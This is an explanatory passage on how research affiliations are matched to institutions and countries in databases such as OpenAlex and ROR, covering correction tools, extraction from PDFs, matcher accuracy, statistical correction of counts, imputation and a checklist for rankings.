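Anyone can suggest a change to a ROR record. If Daniel Roy asked ROR to add Harbour Vision, the invented company from the first section, OpenAlex would import the new record automatically. Its matcher could then choose the correct record, though it could still pick the Californian Harbor Vision if Roy's affiliation didn't include a city.

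| Fault | Who can repair it |
|---|---|
| The publisher's record lacks the affiliation | The publisher |
| ROR lacks the organisation or one of its names | ROR, after a suggestion from anyone |
| The affiliation text is right but the match is wrong | A curator at an OpenAlex member institution, or OpenAlex after a report |
| The paper is in the wrong person's profile | OpenAlex, after a correction to the profile |

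When users report to OpenAlex that an author profile shows the wrong institution, about four times in five the paper's affiliation is correct but the paper has been assigned to the wrong author. Unlinking the affiliation in these cases would remove papers that do belong to the institution.

### Works-magnet and the system that replaced it

In 2024, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research launched Works-magnet, a free tool that let librarians anywhere search the affiliation strings in OpenAlex, find wrong or missing matches and publicly request corrections. France particularly needed it because a French laboratory can have five or more parent organisations.

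Requests soon exceeded the capacity to handle them. *Works-magnet* (Jeangirard, 2025) reports 71,283 requests, while the ministry devoted less than a quarter of one full-time job to the project. OpenAlex also had to verify the requests. According to Borrego and Urbano, the total had reached 106,087 by 30 November 2025, and OpenAlex had closed 51,420 of them.

OpenAlex applied about 165,000 corrections submitted through Works-magnet in early 2026. It then closed that route and replaced it with an editor for its member institutions, whose basic membership costs $5,000 a year. By its spring meeting, it had received 100,000 corrections through the editor. Corrections that used to take months now take a day or two. OpenAlex says it restricted the editor to members because it lacks the resources to train and moderate everyone. According to OpenAlex's *Affiliations*, other users can still report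 individual errors.

A correction in OpenAlex applies to every paper with exactly the same affiliation string, so one mistake can misassign many papers. In a clean-up for Brown University, OpenAlex almost assigned it the papers of a social work school at Washington University in St. Louis, because that school is named after George Warren Brown. In another case, strings that OpenAlex had unlinked from the wrong institute were later matched to a different wrong one, so it advises curators to add the correct link whenever they remove a false one.

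### Do corrections favour institutions with staff?

A curator in OpenAlex can correct the matches between papers and institutions only for their own institution, and has more reason to look for missing papers than for papers that belong to another institution. OpenAlex doesn't review members' corrections before applying them.

The advantage may be small for a large university. Suppose two universities each have 1,000 papers, only one has a curator, and OpenAlex finds 880 papers for each, as the recall at Leiden would imply. In the Leiden sample, at most four of the 19 missed papers had the affiliation text that a curator needs. With the same pattern, the curator could recover only about 25 of the university's 120 missing papers, raising its count to 905, less than 3% above the other's. The advantage would be much larger for an institution whose papers have the right text but use a name that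 the matcher doesn't recognise.

The effect on country totals is harder to judge. French institutions probably gained most from Works-magnet, but people elsewhere used it too. A correction that moves a paper from one French university to another also doesn't change France's total. The ministry publishes the requests along with the email domains of the main contributors, so someone could work out which countries benefited, but nobody seems to have done it.

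AI agents could narrow the gap between institutions by reducing the labour of correcting records. OpenAlex has written a guide for agents that make corrections and recommends leaving ambiguous cases to a human. But the agents can only submit corrections for member institutions, so the membership fee remains a barrier for poorer institutions.

### Getting affiliations out of PDFs

If a record has no affiliation text, software can often recover it from the paper. GROBID, the most widely used tool for this, converts a PDF into labelled fields such as title, author and affiliation. OpenAlex offers GROBID's output for many of its more than 60 million open-access PDFs.

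*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used GROBID to extract affiliations from papers from leading AI conferences. GROBID sometimes missed affiliations or returned untidy ones, such as a department, university and street address run together without commas. The matching software then had to find the university's name in that string.

Language models can extract affiliations from a paper's author block. COMET (2026) used one on every paper that arXiv held in December 2025 and extracted 12.1 million author–affiliation pairs from about 2.8 million papers. ROR's matcher found an organisation for 75.8% of them. These affiliations are especially useful for AI, because arXiv's metadata has none. The dataset includes each paper's DOI, so an analyst could use it to fill in missing countries in OpenAlex records.

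COMET left out about 10,000 papers that were too long for the model. These are only 0.4% of the total, but they may include many papers by large collaborations. COMET's *affiliation parsing lora Qwen3 8B distil GLM 4.5 Air dapo latex* reports a similar weakness in a related model, which often skips some authors in very long lists. For about 4% of papers, that model could not list the authors because an earlier step had lost the author block.

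In the same description, a faulty test made a good method look bad. The model first scored 0.81, but the scoring program treated "LUKASZ PAWELEC" and "Łukasz Pawelec" as different names, and so gave no credit for about 22% of the papers that the model had read correctly. After this was fixed, the score was about 0.91.

Language models can also classify the organisations they find. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) used them to sort arXiv papers into academic, industry, mixed and unknown, and found that the answers were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Those tests used models from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive. An analyst can check by running two reasonable prompts on the same few hundred papers. If industry's share differs by several percentage points between the two, the result is not reliable.

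### Matching the text to an organisation

S2AFF, a matcher from the academic search service Semantic Scholar, first uses named-entity recognition to label the parts of an affiliation string that name an institution, a country or an address. It then retrieves likely organisations from the Research Organization Registry (ROR), and finally ranks them and picks the best. AffilGood, a set of tools and test data released in 2024, also handles strings that contain several affiliations, by separating them before it labels their parts.

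S2AFF assumes that each affiliation string refers to one organisation, which isn't always true. In *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers*, Kallipoliti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a medical centre in Shenzhen whose single affiliation string contains two organisations. Their matcher, AffRo, can return several organisations for one string.

AffRo uses rules instead of a trained model. It reduces words to a common root, so that "Universität" and "Université" both become "univer". It then splits the affiliation string at commas and similar marks and discards parts that seem to name only a department or an address. It compares the rest with the names of ROR organisations in the countries mentioned in the string, and accepts a match if the names are similar enough. If the string is only "Google", AffRo matches it to the parent company, which would credit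 the paper to the United States wherever its authors worked.

Kallipoliti and colleagues tested the matchers on 1,374 strings from Crossref. Two experts labelled each string, and a third settled the 110 disagreements. The last column shows how many links each matcher would record for every 100 that exist.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | Recorded links per 100 true links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffRo, strict settings | 98.0% | 82.1% | 84 |
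| AffRo, balanced settings | 96.5% | 91.0% | 94 |
| S2AFF | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88 |
| OpenAlex's matcher at the time | 91.4% | 92.9% | 102 |

OpenAlex's matcher had the lowest precision but would have produced the most accurate total, because its false matches almost exactly offset the links it missed. The strict version of AffRo would suit screening for ties to a listed organisation, where a false match can harm an innocent researcher, but an analyst using it to count papers would need to correct the total.

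AffRo's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because Kallipoliti and colleagues appear to have tuned its settings on the same strings they used for the comparison. On a separate set of 30,740 strings, its accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 92.7% for S2AFF and 92.0% for OpenAlex. The main test also left out strings for which the experts couldn't find a suitable ROR record. These are the strings most likely to cause false matches, so all the matchers would probably have lower precision in a real database.

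OpenAlex's own figures show a similar difference between test sets. OpenAlex reported about 93% precision and 92% recall for its earlier matcher on the AffilGood test data. On a random sample of OpenAlex affiliation strings, what appears to be the same matcher identified exactly the right institutions only 73% of the time. The second test is stricter, because a string with two institutions fails if the matcher finds only one.

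Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A two-stage registry-anchored approach for precision improvement in organization name recognition*, built a matcher for organization names in PubMed papers on digital health. It first accepts only exact matches to names in ROR whose location also fits, then uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates spelling differences, on the remaining strings. On 46,378 author affiliations labelled by hand, it had 97% precision and 93% recall. Fuzzy matching alone had 77% precision.

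Fuzzy matching, which followed exact matching, was much less reliable than the overall precision suggests. It reportedly added 2,036 correct links and 462 wrong ones, a precision of about 82%. This barely lowered overall precision because exact matching had already found over 36,000 correct links. But the strings that exact matching missed may come disproportionately from small organisations, whose counts could be much less accurate than average.

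Better matching can also look like growth in research. When OpenAlex added ROR's newer method to its matcher, 2.2 million works gained affiliations (ROR, 2025). ROR made that method the default for its own matching service on 26 May 2026 (ROR, *Default affiliation matching strategy is now single search*, 2026), so a script that doesn't specify a method may give different results before and after that date. The safest way to study a trend is to run one version of the software on the records from every year.

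### Correcting a total with a checked sample

An analyst who knows the precision and recall of a count can turn the earlier formula around to estimate the true number:

true count ≈ recorded count × precision / recall

With 98% precision and 90% recall, for example, 1,000 papers listed for a country become about 1,089.

Precision is easier to measure than recall. To measure precision, the analyst takes a random sample of the papers the database lists for a country, opens each one and checks the affiliation. To measure recall, the analyst takes a sample of the country's papers from a source independent of the database, such as universities' own records, and checks how many of them the database lists for that country. Both samples should be of papers rather than affiliation strings, because one wrongly matched string may appear on a single paper or on thousands.

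Estimates of precision (the share of listed papers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual papers that are listed) both have sampling error. Suppose a database lists 100,000 papers for a country. An analyst checks 200 of them and finds 196 correct, then looks up 200 papers from an independent source and finds 180 in the database. The corrected total is about 108,900, with a 95% range of roughly 103,400 to 114,400. Most of this uncertainty comes from the recall estimate. Samples four times as large would halve the range.

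The correction gives the wrong total if the analyst defines recall differently from the formula. In Kang and colleagues' results, for example, fuzzy matching alone recorded 36,766 links, with a reported precision of 77% and recall of 83%. Applied to the exact counts behind those percentages, the formula gives 34,169 true links. That estimate must be too low, because their two-stage matcher found 38,305 correct links in the same data.

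The likely reason is that they counted an affiliation matched to the wrong institution only as a false match, although it is also a missed link. Their other results imply about 42,000 true links, so the recall of fuzzy matching was about 68%. With that figure, the formula gives the right total.

Each country also needs its own rates, because applying the same rates to every country would leave their shares and ranking unchanged. In the next example, the country with fewer recorded papers actually has more papers.

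| | Recorded | Precision | Recall | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 1,089 |
| Country B | 900 | 95% | 70% | 1,221 |

Zhao and Chen found that Clarivate's author profiles had clearly better precision and recall for American researchers than for Chinese or European ones. A headcount of Chinese researchers corrected with the American error rates would therefore be wrong. An analyst also can't use institutions' error rates to correct countries' totals, because some of the errors cancel out in those totals.

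### Reweighting by publisher

When the country is missing from many records, an analyst can use the papers with known countries to represent the others from the same publisher. Suppose publishers A and B have 100 papers each. Publisher A supplies every affiliation, but only 10 of publisher B's papers have a known country.

| | Papers | Known country | Known to be Chinese | Chinese share of known papers | Estimated Chinese papers |
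|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher A | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| Publisher B | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50 |
| Both | 200 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% | 70 |

Of the 110 papers with a known country, 25 are from China, or 22.7%. This share gives publisher B too little weight, because B published half of the 200 papers but only 10 of the 110 with a known country. Reweighting counts each of those 10 papers ten times, which raises the Chinese share to 70 of 200, or 35%.

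Reweighting assumes that each publisher's papers with a known country have the same mix of countries as its other papers. If only 20% of publisher B's other 90 papers are Chinese, the true Chinese share across both publishers is 21.5%. The reweighted figure would then be much further from the true share than the figure based only on papers with a known country.

Reweighting by publisher assumes that a publisher's articles with a recorded institution are representative of those without one, which could easily be false for AI. In the first Walden snapshot that Jahn studied, only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution, so each would have to represent about 16 articles. Many of the 6.3% may have got their affiliations from PubMed, in which case reweighting would use medical papers to estimate who wrote the computer science papers.

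Dividing the papers by field and year as well as publisher would help, but some groups would have very few or no papers with a known country. Even in the simple example, the 50% for publisher B comes from ten papers. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% range for the overall share would still run from about 20% to 50%.

A better solution is to look up a sample of the missing papers. Suppose an analyst randomly chose 200 papers from the AI Index's unknown category for 2024, read their first pages and found that 60 were Chinese. China's share of all AI papers would then be about 29.5% (17.8 + 0.30 × 39.25), with a 95% range of roughly 27% to 32%. Without the sample, the share could be anywhere from 17.8% to 57.0%. The calculation treats each unknown credit as one paper from one country.

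### Imputation and sensitivity analysis

Imputation means filling in missing values, in this case each paper's country. The simplest version gives each paper its most likely country, but this exaggerates the output of large countries. If every paper with a missing country had a 30% chance of being from China and a smaller chance of being from any other given country, this method would assign them all to China.

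Multiple imputation fills in a paper's missing country by choosing one at random, in proportion to each country's probability. The analyst first builds a model that predicts these probabilities from details such as the paper's publisher, field and year. The analyst then uses the model to fill in all the gaps and calculates each country's share. After repeating this perhaps 20 times, the analyst averages each country's results and uses the differences between runs to estimate the uncertainty.

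The model must also allow for uncertainty in its estimates. For publisher B, the 50% chance that a missing paper is Chinese is based on only ten papers, so each round should start by drawing a new plausible value, such as 38% or 61%. China's overall share then typically varies by about 7 percentage points. Using exactly 50% in every round would reduce that variation to about 2.4 points, which understates the uncertainty from such a small sample.

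Adding authors' names to the model's inputs might improve its predictions, but it could also introduce a bias. A model that learns to associate Chinese names with China would assign some papers by Chinese researchers in the United States to the wrong country.

Multiple imputation still assumes that missing papers resemble known ones with the same details. The analyst can't test this assumption with the data, so should use sensitivity analysis to see how much the answer changes if it is wrong. For the two publishers, China's overall share is 21.5% if 20% of the missing papers are Chinese, 35% if half are, and 48.5% if 80% are. A claim that China wrote more than 30% of the papers holds only if at least 39% of the missing ones are Chinese, and readers can judge whether that is likely.

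### Comparing databases

Van Eck and colleagues couldn't detect Leiden papers that both OpenAlex and OpenAIRE had missed, but a method ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many there were.

The samples imply that OpenAlex and OpenAIRE both found about 30,400 of Leiden's papers, while OpenAlex found about 4,500 that OpenAIRE missed and OpenAIRE found about 4,600 that OpenAlex missed. If the two databases miss papers independently, both missed about 4,500 × 4,600 / 30,400, or roughly 700. Including these papers would lower OpenAlex's recall from 88% to 87%.

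The real number is probably higher, because the databases' errors aren't independent. If a publisher withholds author affiliations, both databases may miss the same papers. OpenAlex, Crossref and COMET have also all used ROR's newer matching method, so they can make the same false match. Agreement between databases is stronger evidence when they get affiliations from different sources and match them in different ways.

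### A checklist for rankings

Anyone who publishes a ranking of countries or institutions should:

- name the database, the date of the download and the version of any matching software;
- state the counting rule, the definition of AI and how the ranking treats company laboratories abroad;
- report the unknown share for every year, and give countries' shares both with and without the unknown papers;
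- check a random sample by hand for each country or institution whose place is in doubt, including some papers with no known country;
- recalculate earlier years from the same data before reporting a rise or fall;
- publish the list of papers, so that others can check the affiliations.

Anyone who reads one should ask:

- whether the unknown share changed in the same year as the result;
- whether the gap between two neighbours is larger than the likely error, which for institutions can easily be 5–10%;
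- whether a count of people has separate merging and splitting rates for each country;
- whether a database with different sources gives the same order.
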